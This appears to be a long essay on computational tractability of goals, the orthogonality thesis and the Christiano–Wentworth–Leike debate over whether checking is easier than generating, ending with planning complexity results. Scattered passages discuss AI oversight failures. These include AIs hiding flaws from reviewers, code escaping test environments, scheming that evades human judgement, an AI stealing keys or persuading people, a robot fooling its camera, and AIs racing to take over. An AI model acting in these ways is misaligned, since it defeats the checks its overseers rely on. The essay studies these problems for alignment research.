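An agent might understand its goal perfectly and still lose to agents with goals that take less effort to pursue. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* describes a scenario in which several AIs compete and one stops putting effort into paperclips. That AI becomes better at surviving than the others and eventually displaces them. On this view, an AI's initial goal is unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point.

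*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a more careful version of this argument. It grants that strange minds are possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it. But it rejects the expectation that an AI able to reflect on and improve itself would keep a narrow goal left over from training. Following the philosopher Nick Land, it predicts that competition will favour agents that value intelligence itself.

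The essay calls the disadvantage of narrow goals a "compute penalty". A paperclip maximizer has to keep translating between physics and the everyday idea of a paperclip. It also has to keep wanting paperclips after learning that this goal was an accident of its training, and to refuse changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive. Meanwhile, it has to defend itself against rivals without these burdens. The translation is part of the work of checking outcomes, and the rest is the work of keeping the goal. Yudkowsky agrees that the second burden would count against the strong form. The essay does not estimate the penalty or cite a complexity theorem.

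Even a small penalty could matter if competition lasts long enough. In the comments on Yudkowsky's article, Christiano imagined two projects racing to take over the world, one of them 5% less productive. If luck typically changes a project's productivity by a factor of two, the less productive project still has about a 48% chance of winning. He added that its disadvantage grows if luck averages out over time. On the same assumptions, its chance falls to about 5% if average performance over 1,000 independent periods decides the winner.

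The selection argument is weak if a single short race decides everything. The essay accepts that the best objection to it is that a system with a narrow goal might win once and then suppress all competitors. It replies that the winner would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and watch for new threats, all of which take intelligence. But the winner could value intelligence as a means to these ends, as Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer does. The selection argument works only if there is a rival with a goal that takes less computation, and the winner may have eliminated all such rivals.

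Valuing intelligence may not avoid the penalty either. Intelligence isn't a basic quantity in physics any more than paperclips are, so an agent that wanted more of it would have to decide what counts as intelligence. Competition also doesn't always reward intelligence. One commenter pointed out that ants do very well by being suited to their surroundings, and that huge numbers of simple, fast-copying AIs might outcompete a few clever ones. The essay's author replied that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future.

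The essay names findings that would count against its view, including capable models that keep their literal training targets through major changes of ontology, and agents with narrow targets that regularly beat agents optimizing for intelligence. Such findings would test the essay's predictions about which agents will arise and last. Those predictions could all come true even if a paperclip maximizer is possible.

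### Goals that a system can supervise

Yudkowsky reports, with the caution "if we're quoting him correctly", that Christiano thinks there is a significant chance, though it isn't the most likely possibility, that only some tractable goals can stay stable in powerful agents with limited computing power. One possible reason is that such an agent retrains parts of itself and may be able to supervise the retraining properly only for goals that are direct functions of its sense data. The hypothesis concerns a single system and doesn't depend on competitors.

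Suppose a warehouse robot retrains the part of itself that decides where to put boxes. If its goal is for the camera to show full shelves, it can score each attempt from the camera image. If its goal is for the shelves to be full, it also has to detect attempts that fool the camera, such as putting a photograph in front of the lens. Filling the shelves may be no harder than making the camera show full shelves, but it is harder to check, and a part trained on bad checks may end up pursuing the camera goal instead.

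Christiano's own comments under the Arbital article describe three ways in which orthogonality might fail:

- A powerful agent may contain many internal processes, some of which would spread at the expense of its overall goal unless it constantly suppressed them. An agent that simply wanted to expand could spend less on suppression.
- Optimizing sense data may be a core part of some useful algorithms, and redirecting them to goals about the outside world may use up a constant fraction of the agent's resources.
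- Behaviour at intermediate levels of organization may have to reflect the goal, so that agents with more complex goals have to do slightly more work.

He illustrates the last possibility with a system that devotes one billionth of its storage or internal communication to its goal. The goal can then guide only fairly large-scale decisions, and everything on a smaller scale has to be useful for any goal. The system could save space by storing a short pointer, such as "I want whatever is written in that envelope", but even a pointer may take more space than the simplest goals.

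None of this implies that an agent with a complex goal would need exponentially more time, but even a small constant loss would violate Christiano's strict standard of efficiency. The best reply is that nobody has shown such a loss exists. The formal designs that Yudkowsky cites allow any utility function, and one of Taylor's commenters was confident that designers could build something like an immune system against rogue internal processes. Christiano didn't claim to have shown a loss, but he thought people understood too little to share Yudkowsky's 99% confidence in orthogonality.

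If computational limits prevent a powerful agent from pursuing some goal efficiently, he thinks that goal is much more likely to be human values than making paperclips. He wrote that most plausible failures of orthogonality are "bad news, perhaps very bad news".

### Judging actions by all their consequences

Moral goals may also be hard to act on for a more ordinary reason, which is that actions have too many combinations and consequences. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, applies complexity theory to the main kinds of ethical theory. He introduces the subject with a salad bar. Sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each taste good and yet be horrible together, so someone who wants the best salad has to consider combinations. If we replace ingredients with actions and taste with moral value, the problem is:

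- *Input:* a set A = {a₁, …, aₙ} of possible actions, and a function v that gives a value to every subset of A.
- *Output:* a subset S of A for which v(S) is as high as possible.

With n actions, there are 2^n − 1 combinations of at least one action. For 30 actions that is 1,073,741,823, and someone who judged one per second would need 34 years. Stenseke describes the salad problem as an optimization version of *subset sum*, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some numbers in a list of whole numbers add up to a given target. Suppose that action aᵢ costs wᵢ, and that the value of a set of actions is −|total cost − T|, where T is the budget. The highest value is 0 if and only if some set of actions costs exactly T. A fast method for finding the best set would therefore solve subset sum quickly, so the salad problem is NP-hard.

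This assumes that v has a short description, such as the formula about costs. If a program were instead given a table of every combination's value, it could simply pick the largest entry.

In this example, it is easy to score any one set of actions but hard to find the best set. Other parts of moral choice can also make it hard to evaluate a policy, because the agent has to work out the probable effects of its actions in a world it only partly observes. Stenseke also finds intractable or undecidable problems in theories based on duties and virtues, and says that "perfect moral machines are impossible".

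These results concern machines that must find exactly the right answer. Stenseke focuses on exact solutions because he thinks ethical theories require them, but he notes that approximate methods can solve many intractable problems in polynomial time, with a guaranteed limit on how far the answer is from the best. An agent may want the best outcome but settle for a good one, as charities do when they choose projects without comparing every possible combination.

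The argument also applies to maximizing paperclips. If v(S) is the number of paperclips that a set S of actions would produce, and the actions interact, finding the best set can be just as hard. So the theorem gives no reason to think that intelligent agents are more likely to have one of these goals than the other.

Computational limits could exclude a moral goal that required the agent to do the calculation itself. "Act only after proving that no other action is better" is a rule about how to decide, and an agent that can't complete the proofs can't follow it. Stenseke observes that ethical theories don't clearly separate what counts as good from how to decide what to do. But consequentialism is usually read as a standard for judging actions, and an agent can try to meet that standard even if it often falls short.

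### Problems that no intelligence can solve efficiently

A broader version of the argument is that hardness limits every possible mind. *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay on the website of the investment firm Pebblebed, objects to AI safety advocates who imagine a superintelligence with almost unlimited powers. It argues that computational hardness has an exact definition and "intelligence" does not. Its examples are the NP-hard problems of finding the shortest round trip, satisfying a logical formula, and packing the most valuable items into a bag without exceeding a weight limit. The essay argues that any AI will run into such problems everywhere. It describes them as boxes that no intelligence can escape, and suggests building safeguards out of them, as cryptographers do.

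This is a reasonable objection to anyone who assumes that a superintelligence could compute whatever it liked, but it has no bearing on what a superintelligence would want. An AI can have the goal of finding the shortest round trip through a million cities and never succeed, just as Bostrom's AI can keep calculating the digits of pi without ever finishing. If hard problems limit every agent, they limit both an agent that wants paperclips and one that wants human welfare.

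The argument is weaker than the image of a box suggests, even as a claim about what an AI can achieve. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and few goals need exact solutions. Helsgaun's route through Sweden was good enough for any traveller long before anyone proved it was the shortest. Encryption provides more protection, because cryptographers choose problems whose typical instances they believe are hard. But as Pebblebed itself says, an attacker with the key doesn't have to solve the hard problem. An AI could try to steal the key or persuade someone to hand it over.

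## Whether checking is easier than finding: the theoretical dispute

Encryption works because a key is easy to test but hard to find, and many people expect most tasks to be like this. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, stated this as a general principle in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022): "Evaluation is easier than generation." Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Leike wanted AI systems to do much of this research while people checked the results, which saves labour only if checking the research takes less work than doing it.

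If the principle held for every task, any goal that was hard to check would be at least as hard to achieve, and "tractable" would be much less ambiguous.

### The case for easier checking

Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives a simple example. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but once you have the right pair, a computer can confirm it in a split second.

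Complexity theory seems to generalize such examples. If P differs from NP, as nearly all theorists believe, there are problems for which a program can check a solution quickly but can't find one quickly. Leike adds that known algorithms show the same pattern on many practical problems, including satisfying logical formulas and searching for proofs.

Most of his evidence comes from ordinary life. Football fans can tell who is winning a match, although few of them could play in it. Shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Companies spend far less time judging their employees' work than the employees spend doing it. If those judgments were uninformative, promotions and dismissals would be close to random.

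His numerical example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that its reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. When two separate committees reviewed the same papers, they made the same decision 77% of the time. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because the conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree on 62.5% of them. Reviewers can also agree because they make the same mistakes. So 12 hours of checking gives some information about a paper, but may not be enough to tell whether its results are correct.

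Leike accepts that there are exceptions. It is easier to write your own signature than to judge whether a squiggle is your signature. It is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog, but very hard to tell whether a file is an encrypted picture of a dog. (Digital signatures work the other way round, as an audience member pointed out at Leike's 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. They are very hard to produce without a secret key, but anyone can verify them.) Consumers also can't assess nutritional supplements without expensive laboratory equipment, and Leike notes that supplements often lack the benefits their makers claim.

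Leike grants that his examples of easy checking don't prove that alignment research is easier to check than to do, though he thinks they are strong evidence that it is. If checking weren't easier, he argues, human researchers would be in trouble even without AI, because someone who found a solution couldn't convince anyone else that it worked.

### What P and NP leave out

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, rejected the inference from complexity theory in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). NP includes, by definition, only problems whose solutions are easy to check. P ≠ NP therefore implies that some of these problems have solutions that are hard to find, but it can't show that solutions to problems in general are usually easy to check.

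His counterexample resembles the two-line loop that never stops, but uses a program that eventually halts. Such a program is trivial to write, since one that prints "hello" will do, but no test can determine for every program whether it halts.

Several readers objected that these tasks aren't comparable, because the writer needs to succeed only once and the test has to handle every program. One of them thought the fair comparison was with generating all the programs that halt, which he took to be impossible too. But a computer can list them all, if the list may go on forever. It runs every program in parallel, a few steps at a time, and prints each one that stops. This still doesn't decide which programs halt, because a program that isn't on the list yet may appear later. So this objection doesn't refute Wentworth's example.

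Producing a complete finite list can't be much easier than checking one. Another reader pointed out that anyone who can produce the list can check somebody else's by producing it again and comparing the two.

### Asking for a clearer answer

Paul Christiano replied that most people's confidence in checking comes from everyday experience. Reviewing papers is easier than writing them, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and people can tell whether software is useful to them more easily than they could write it. He thought these cases were relevant to delegating work to AI because they are so common where people already delegate work.

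He saw Wentworth's example as a complicated version of an ordinary one. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall, a twelve-inch pile obviously qualifies. To judge a pile of 6.0000001 inches, you would need very precise instruments and a view about what "tall" means, but you could just ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who asks for a halting program might receive one that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. This program halts only if the axioms are inconsistent. The person doesn't have to settle whether they are and can say "try again".

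This makes the checker's job much easier. Her test must never accept a bad answer, but it can reject good answers that are hard to recognize. For example, she could accept only programs with no loops and no functions that call themselves. These programs always halt, and it is easy to scan for loops. Similarly, many websites make users write in a simple notation such as Markdown instead of HTML, because it is hard to verify that HTML is harmless.

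A strict test may exclude every useful answer. For example, someone who wants a web browser can't insist on a program without loops. Asking for another answer works only if some adequate answer is easy to check.

### Flaws that someone has hidden

Wentworth replied that checking is hard when a claim covers all possible inputs, particularly if there is an adversary, and that borderline cases weren't the main difficulty. An adversary will look for a program that seems fine but isn't, because the checker would reject one that looked doubtful.

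Claims about all inputs can be hard to check even when the number of inputs is finite. *A Note on the Hardness of Verifying and Generating Reductions* (2026) considers a program M that translates inputs for one logic circuit, F, into inputs for another, G. The translation is correct if F(y) = G(M(y)) for every string y of n bits. Checking this is co-NP-complete, even if M has to finish within a fixed number of steps. To see why, suppose M leaves its input unchanged and G always outputs 0. The translation is then correct exactly when F never outputs 1, and deciding whether a circuit ever outputs 1 is NP-complete. Testing every 100-bit input would take about 10^30 tests, but a single input on which the outputs differ is enough to show the translation is wrong.

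Wentworth gave the example of computer security, where he thinks writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure. He also argued that Christiano's everyday cases depend on low standards. Reviewers don't have to catch every problem in a paper, and if missing one carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Similarly, in his view, fraud is easier to catch than to commit only if investigators can let most of it go.

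Christiano answered that if an error in a paper carried a death sentence, nobody would be competent to write papers either. He also said that delegating work to AI requires only a "meaningful probability" of catching fraud.

Whether that is enough depends on how much harm a miss does. Suppose an auditor has a 30% chance of catching each fraudulent invoice. If the checks are independent, a supplier who sends ten has less than a 3% chance of getting away with all ten, so the audit may deter fraud even though it misses most of it. But an audit like this is a poor safeguard against a single irreversible act, because it would miss 70% of such acts.

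### Confirming a flaw that someone has found

Christiano thought checking is hard mainly because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while a defender has to search everywhere. But a security hole is usually easy to confirm once someone has found it. One AI could therefore write software while others looked for holes, and people would judge only the flaws the others reported.

Leike described the same approach in his talk. If someone tells you which input triggers a bug and which line of code is wrong, confirming the bug is much easier than finding it would have been. He imagined people checking simple AI assistants, using those assistants to check more difficult work, and so on. He said that knowing when to trust an assistant was still an open problem.

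In complexity terms, this replaces a co-NP question with an NP question. The claim that a piece of code has no hole is about every input, but the claim that it has one has a short proof, namely an input that exploits the hole.

One reader asked how this could ever show that a program was safe. You could keep fixing reported flaws indefinitely and still have no reason to trust a report that none were left. Such a report is good evidence only if the AIs looking for flaws would probably have found and reported any that remained. Leike proposed measuring this by planting flaws and seeing whether people with AI help can find them. The results may be too optimistic, though, because planted flaws can be easier to find than natural ones.

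Christiano wanted to see a vulnerability that was hard to recognize even after somebody had pointed it out. Wentworth replied that people would rarely notice such cases even if they were common, so the lack of known examples was very weak evidence that they were rare. He suggested that juries provide indirect evidence. Since juries are notoriously unreliable, he reasoned, there must be cases in which one lawyer points out a real problem in another's argument and the jurors can't confirm it. Another reader objected that juries may instead be unreliable because jurors misunderstand or ignore the legal criteria.

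Christiano thought one could look for less extreme cases, such as flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm. He added that people can settle disputes about software by testing it. If Alice claims that a program has a hole and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can prove the hole exists by attacking the program. He had also looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognize a trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out.

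Software suits Christiano's argument well because people can usually run it. Leike noted that running code isn't always safe. If a reviewer suspects that code will break out of its test environment, she can't run it to find out, and rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

Some other work has no such test. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that estimating whether a new AI system is scheming, or secretly working against its developers, involves "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Asking for another answer doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake each time, and it can even make things worse. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* argued that selecting research that looks promising to human reviewers also selects for research that fools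 them. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike himself reported little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though his team's research on supervising AI focused on them for much of 2025.

### Answers that come with proofs

Several readers thought that Wentworth's example left out the proof. Whoever supplies a program should also have to show that it halts, and if the proof is too hard to follow, the checker can send both back. It therefore helps to separate three tasks:

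- *Checking a bare answer:* Does this program halt?
- *Checking an answer with a proof:* Does this argument show that this program halts?
- *Deciding every instance:* Is there a method that correctly tells us, for any program, whether it halts?

The answer to the last question is no. But a computer can check a formal proof line by line, and some bare answers, such as a program with no loops, are also easy to check. A proof that a program halts can be just a number of steps, since the checker can run the program for that many steps and see whether it stops. This check isn't always practical, because a short program can run for an enormous time before it stops.

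A comment on Wentworth's post, *How do I know that I generated a program that halts?*, points out that the writer of the program needs some reason to think it halts. If she has a proof, checking it is part of producing the answer. If she instead used a process she trusts, a fair comparison would let the checker know about that process too.

This is a good reply when short proofs exist, but they may not always exist. If NP and co-NP differ, as most theorists believe, no proof system has short proofs for every correct translation between circuits.

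A proof is also useless unless we can say exactly what it has to prove. A commenter on Wentworth's later essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, imagined an AI that supplies a proof that a particular refrigerator is the best one for him, given his long-term values. He couldn't check the proof, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether its assumptions about them are right. Another commenter replied that this isn't a problem in the complexity theorist's sense, because nobody can describe even a very slow procedure for solving it. Faster computers wouldn't help until someone had worked out what the values were.

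### A product of two primes

One reader suggested the product of two large primes as a better example than the halting program. Such a product is easy to make. About one in 2,300 numbers with 1,000 digits is prime, so a computer that tests random odd numbers of that length will find a prime after about 1,150 attempts on average. Each test is fast because the computer can tell whether a number is prime without looking for its factors. It then finds another prime in the same way and multiplies the two.

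Suppose someone receives only the product, which has about 2,000 digits, and must decide whether it has exactly two prime factors. She can quickly show that it isn't prime, but this doesn't tell her whether it has two large prime factors or three. The reader assumed that she would have to factor the number. Researchers believe that factoring is hard for ordinary computers, but nobody has proved this, and nobody has proved that the factors can't be counted without finding them. If P = NP, factoring the number and counting its factors are both easy. A large enough quantum computer could also factor it quickly.

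If the maker also supplies the two primes, the checker can quickly multiply them and test that each is prime. If the maker supplies three prime factors instead, the checker can confirm just as quickly that the answer is no. So the problem is in both NP and co-NP, and it is hard only when the checker doesn't have the factors.

Cook's example also used a product of two large primes, but to support the opposite conclusion. He fixed the product and asked for its factors, which are hard to find but easy to check. If the task is instead to produce any such product, making one is easy but recognizing one is hard.

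This example depends on randomness. If the maker used a short procedure with no random choices, a checker who knew the procedure could run it and compare the results. If the maker used N random bits, the checker would have 2^N possible results to compare, which is far too many when N is in the thousands.

### A string with no short description

The maker of a product of two primes can prove what she has made by revealing the factors. Sometimes the maker has no proof either. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of 0s and 1s is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, in some fixed programming language. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A string made by tossing a coin n times almost certainly has high complexity, as we can show by counting programs:

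1. There are at most 2^k programs with exactly k bits. The number of programs shorter than n − 10 bits is therefore at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−11), which equals 2^(n−10) − 1.
2. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than 2^(n−10) strings have a complexity below n − 10.
3. There are 2^n strings of n bits, and the coin is equally likely to produce any of them. The probability that the complexity is below n − 10 is therefore less than 2^(n−10)/2^n = 1/1024.

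Anyone with a coin can therefore produce a string whose complexity is at least n − 10, with probability above 1 − 1/1024. But if n is large, nobody can prove that a particular string has this property.

This follows from a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. For any consistent formal system that can handle basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check, there is a limit L such that the system can't prove that any particular string has a complexity of at least L.

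To see why, imagine a program that goes through all possible proofs in order. When it finds a proof that some string has a complexity of at least L, it prints that string and stops. Suppose the program takes 100,000 bits, not counting the number L. If L is a million, writing it down takes only about 20 more bits. So if the system contained such a proof, a program of about 100,020 bits would print a string that supposedly no program shorter than a million bits can print. By tracing the short program's steps, the system could also prove that the program prints this string, and would then contradict itself. A consistent system therefore contains no such proof.

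With these numbers, 1,000,010 coin tosses will very probably produce a string with a complexity of at least a million, but the system can't prove that any particular string is that complex. A stronger system may have a higher limit, but with enough tosses the string's complexity will very probably exceed that limit too.

Neither asking again nor demanding a proof helps here. Every string of this length is an unclear case, and a checker who insisted on a proof would have to reject them all. Watching someone toss the coin would give her evidence about how the string was made, but she wouldn't have that evidence if she received only the string. A string can look random even though a short program can print it, as with the first million binary digits of pi.

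Christiano's point about confirming flaws still applies. If somebody finds a short program that prints the string and finishes in a reasonable time, we can run it and confirm that the string's complexity is low. But failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

### Easier is not the same as easy

Neither checking nor producing is easier for every task. One of Wentworth's readers explained a limited sense in which checking is never harder. If some algorithm finds a proof for a yes-or-no problem whenever the answer is yes, we can define a new kind of proof that is just a blank page, which the checker "verifies" by running the algorithm herself. Checking is then no harder than finding, but it saves her no work. If P ≠ NP, checking does save a great deal of work on some problems. The blank-page argument applies only when we can choose what counts as a proof, so it doesn't help someone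 who has to judge a bare number or program.

In his later essay, Wentworth wrote that much of his disagreement with Christiano about AI arose because Christiano, as Wentworth understood him, believed that checking solutions is generally "easy". Wentworth thinks that if he carefully researched the objects in his house, most would turn out to have flaws he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. For example, a chair may feel comfortable in the shop and cause neck pain months later. Some commenters replied that he was attacking the wrong claim, because finding all the faults in a chair may be hard but is still easier than making a better chair from scratch.

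Wentworth answered that we can't safely delegate alignment work on an AI system if even one of its properties is both necessary for our survival and hard to verify. A property can be hard to verify even if his critics are right that checking is easier than finding. For example, if research takes 10,000 hours to produce and 5,000 hours to check, someone with only 100 hours still can't check it.

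## Planning over a fixed number of steps

Wentworth and Christiano argued mostly from examples, because nobody has a general measure of how hard an everyday task is to do or to check. For planning under chance, complexity theorists know the complexity classes of both policy evaluation and policy existence for many combinations of domain and policy, so we can compare the two directly. The results depend on what the agent can see, whether the description is flat or succinct, and what form the policy must take. They also depend on a limit on the number of steps, without which some of these problems become undecidable.

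### What the agent can see

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) studies problems with flat descriptions. Deciding whether a good enough policy exists is P-complete if the agent sees the whole state (an MDP), NP-complete if it sees nothing, and PSPACE-complete if its observations may leave out part of the state (a POMDP).

Planning is harder for an agent that sees something than for one that sees nothing, even though observations can only improve the best achievable score. A blind agent can only follow a fixed sequence of actions, which is short enough to write down, whereas an agent with partial information needs a response to everything it might observe.

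With full observation, the best action depends only on the current state and the number of steps left, so an algorithm can work backwards from the last step, as we did for the sand castle. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, it scores a million combinations of state, action and step instead of listing all 10^100,000 policies. The planning problem is P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in P. It has a fast algorithm, but sharing the work among many processors most likely won't speed it up much. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that parallel algorithms can solve the problem very quickly if the result of every action is certain.

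The backwards method fails when the state is partly hidden, because the agent has to act on its history of observations instead of the state. With two possible observations at each step, there are 2 + 4 + … + 2^30 = 2,147,483,646 histories over 30 steps, and a policy that uses all the available information needs an entry for each history. Storing the policy more compactly is unlikely to help in general. According to Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, most likely no program can choose optimal actions as it goes along using polynomial time and memory, even after unlimited computation in advance.

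Lusena and colleagues trace this difficulty to a game against chance. The agent sets one on-off switch, a coin toss sets the next, the agent sees the result and sets the third, and so on. The agent wins if the final settings satisfy a given list of conditions. Deciding whether the agent has a strategy that wins more than half the time is PSPACE-complete.

With 100 switches there are about 10^30 possible settings, too many for a flat description to have a state for each. The construction instead records the setting of one switch, chosen at random and hidden from the agent. This takes only 200 states (100 switches with two values each). The agent later has to repeat all its settings while the process goes through the conditions, and if it contradicts the record, it earns nothing from then on. Since any switch might be the recorded one, the agent risks being caught whenever it changes an answer.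 Over enough rounds of the game, the agent gains too little from cheating to matter.

### Eight ways to build a sand castle

The sand-castle domain is small enough for us to compare evaluation and search completely. As before, digging produces a moat half the time, and building succeeds with probability 1/4 on bare sand and 1/2 behind a moat, which a failed attempt may destroy. An agent that has to fix three actions in advance can choose from eight sequences:

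| Sequence | Chance of a castle |
|---|---|
| build, build, build | 37/64 = 0.578 |
| dig, build, build | 36/64 = 0.563 |
| build, dig, build | 34/64 = 0.531 |
| dig, dig, build | 28/64 = 0.438 |
| build, build, dig | 28/64 = 0.438 |
| dig, build, dig | 24/64 = 0.375 |
| build, dig, dig | 16/64 = 0.25 |
| dig, dig, dig | 0 |

For example, the score for "build, dig, build" is 1/4 + 3/4 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 34/64. "Dig, dig, build", which Goldsmith and colleagues use as their example of a fixed sequence, ties for fourth.

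The work of trying every sequence doubles with each extra step. There are 1,024 sequences of 10 steps, more than a billion of 30 steps, and more than 10^18 of 60 steps. Evaluating one sequence takes a few multiplications per step, because there are only three situations to track: a castle, a moat without a castle, and bare sand.

This domain requires no search, because the backwards calculation that favoured building three times also shows that building every time is best for any number of steps. But the margin can be tiny. Over n steps, digging once and then building scores exactly 1/4^n less than building throughout. For ten steps, both sequences succeed about 94% of the time, and the difference is less than one in a million. Comparing them by simulation would take more than 100 billion runs of each to bring the sampling error down to the size of the difference, while the exact calculation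 takes a few dozen multiplications.

### Fixed sequences in a flat domain

The best policy usually depends on the state, so an agent that has to follow a fixed sequence of actions can't use it. Finding the best fixed sequence is then harder than finding the best policy.

*The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk), a longer treatment of the results in the 1997 paper, proves that evaluating a fixed sequence in a flat domain is PL-complete. PL stands for *probabilistic logspace*. A problem is in PL if a coin-tossing program can answer it by majority, as with PP, using memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's size. This is enough memory to simulate one run of a plan. If there are a million states, for example, the program can store the current state's number in 20 bits and needs only a few more to count the steps. Every problem in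 PL is also in P, and parallel computers can solve these problems very quickly.

Deciding whether a good fixed sequence exists is NP-complete. To show that it is hard, Littman and colleagues turn any list of conditions on switches into a planning problem:

1. The first action selects one of the m conditions at random.
2. Each later action sets one switch on or off, in a fixed order. The state records only which condition came up, which switch is next and whether the settings so far satisfy that condition.
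3. After the last switch, the agent reaches the goal if its settings satisfied the selected condition.

A sequence that satisfies every condition succeeds with certainty. Any other sequence fails if the first action selects a condition it doesn't satisfy, so it succeeds with probability at most 1 − 1/m. Therefore, some sequence has a better chance than 1 − 1/m if and only if some setting satisfies all the conditions. With 100 switches and 400 conditions, the domain has only 80,803 states. A computer can evaluate any one sequence almost at once, but there are about 10^30 ways to set the switches.

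The problem is hard because the agent must choose one set of actions that works for all 400 possible conditions. If it could see which condition had come up, it would only have to satisfy that one, which is easy.

In flat domains, evaluating a fixed sequence is easy, but finding a good one is hard if P differs from NP. This is the pattern we would expect from Leike's principle. With succinct descriptions, evaluation becomes hard too.

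### When evaluation is already hard

For succinct domains, Goldsmith and colleagues prove that evaluating a fixed sequence is PP-complete. Their proof uses MAJSAT, the problem of deciding whether most settings of some switches satisfy a given logical formula. Suppose there are three switches, A, B and C, and the formula requires that A or B is on, and that A is off or C is on. Four of the eight settings satisfy it: the two with A off and B on, and the two with A and C both on.

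A formula with n switches can be turned into a planning problem with only one action. The first time the agent takes the action, every switch lands on or off at random, so each of the 2^n settings has probability 1/2^n. The second time, the agent reaches the goal if the setting satisfies the formula and a dead end if it doesn't. The plan "act twice" therefore succeeds with a probability equal to the fraction of settings that satisfy the formula.

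In the example this is exactly one half, so the plan doesn't exceed a threshold of one half, but one more satisfying setting would change the answer. The settings of three switches are easy to count, but 100 switches have about 10^30 settings. The domain's description is still short, because a small circuit can check whether a given setting satisfies the formula.

In this example, it is easy to check whether the agent has reached the goal by looking at the state after the second action. The agent also has no decisions to make, since only one action is available. The only difficulty is working out how likely the plan is to succeed. The same is true of a succinct version of the sand castle example with hundreds of variables for wind, tide and the dampness of the sand. Anyone could see whether there was a castle at the end of the day, but it might be that nobody could calculate exactly how likely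 a given plan was to produce one. So policy evaluation can be as hard as any problem in PP even when outcome scoring is trivial.

### What searching adds

Littman and colleagues introduce a variant called E-MAJSAT to measure how much harder it is to find a plan. The planner sets the first k switches, and the rest land at random. The problem is to decide whether any choice of those k settings makes the formula true in more than half of the cases. This is the ordinary NP-complete problem of satisfying a formula if the planner sets every switch, and MAJSAT if the planner sets none.

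In the example with A, B and C, a planner who controls only A can't satisfy the formula with probability greater than one half. Whether the formula is satisfied depends on B if A is off and on C if A is on. A planner who also controls B can turn A off and B on, which satisfies the formula whatever happens to C.

E-MAJSAT is NP^PP-complete, and it translates into planning much as MAJSAT does. For each switch the planner controls, the domain has an action that turns it on. One more action randomizes the other switches and tests the formula. Deciding whether a good fixed sequence of actions exists in a succinct domain is therefore NP^PP-complete.

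Goldsmith and colleagues found this pattern in most of the cases they studied. If evaluation is complete for a class C, existence is typically complete for NP^C, the class of problems solvable by guessing an answer and checking it with a computation from C. The pattern also holds when each action has only one possible result. In a succinct domain, evaluating a sequence of such actions is P-complete, and deciding whether a good sequence of limited length exists is NP-complete.

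In an exhaustive search, the extra NP multiplies the number of cases to try. Suppose the planner controls 20 switches and another 20 are random. Evaluating one plan means going through about a million settings of the random switches. Evaluating every plan means doing that about a million times, for a total of about a trillion settings. For both problems, the work grows exponentially with the number of switches. The theorems identify the hardest problems in each class, but nobody has proved that NP^PP is larger than PP, so a method for evaluating plans quickly might also make it possible to find good ones quickly.

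Someone who could answer existence questions could also write the plan. She would first ask whether a good plan begins with "dig". If not, she would try "build", and then ask in the same way about the second action. With two possible actions, a plan of 60 steps takes at most 60 questions after she has learned that a good plan exists. Certifying optimality is the reverse of the existence problem. For fixed sequences this is co-NP-complete in flat domains and co-NP^PP-complete in succinct ones. (Problems in co-NP^PP are those whose "no" answers have short proofs that a PP computation can check.)

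### Evaluation and existence compared

Littman and colleagues also consider plans that aren't fixed sequences. In a conditional plan, the next step can depend on what has happened so far. A looping plan can repeat steps. A partially ordered plan leaves the order of some steps open, and its score may be the best, average, or worst score over all the permitted orders. The table covers plans no larger than the description of the domain, and each problem is complete for the class shown.

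| Type of plan | Evaluation, flat | Existence, flat | Evaluation, succinct | Existence, succinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | PL | NP | PP | NP^PP |
| Conditional, no loops | PL | NP | PP | NP^PP |
| Looping | PL | NP | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Partially ordered, best order | NP | NP | NP^PP | NP^PP |
| Partially ordered, average | PP | NP | PP | NP^PP |
| Partially ordered, worst order | co-NP | NP | co-NP^PP | NP^PP |

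Without the limit on size, the only good plans for some succinct domains may be exponentially long, and Littman and colleagues see little point in knowing that such a plan exists if nobody could write it down. The limit also makes the existence problem easier in succinct domains. If the agent sees everything and acts for a polynomial number of steps, deciding whether a good enough plan of any size exists is PSPACE-complete, compared with NP^PP-complete for small plans without loops.

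The difference is much greater for an agent that sees only part of the state. Without the size limit, the succinct problem is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with exponential memory, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves it, whether or not P equals NP. With the limit, the problem is again NP^PP-complete. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* (Mundhenk, 2000) shows that for POMDPs whose policies must have short descriptions, evaluating a policy is also PP-complete and finding the best one is also NP^PP-complete.

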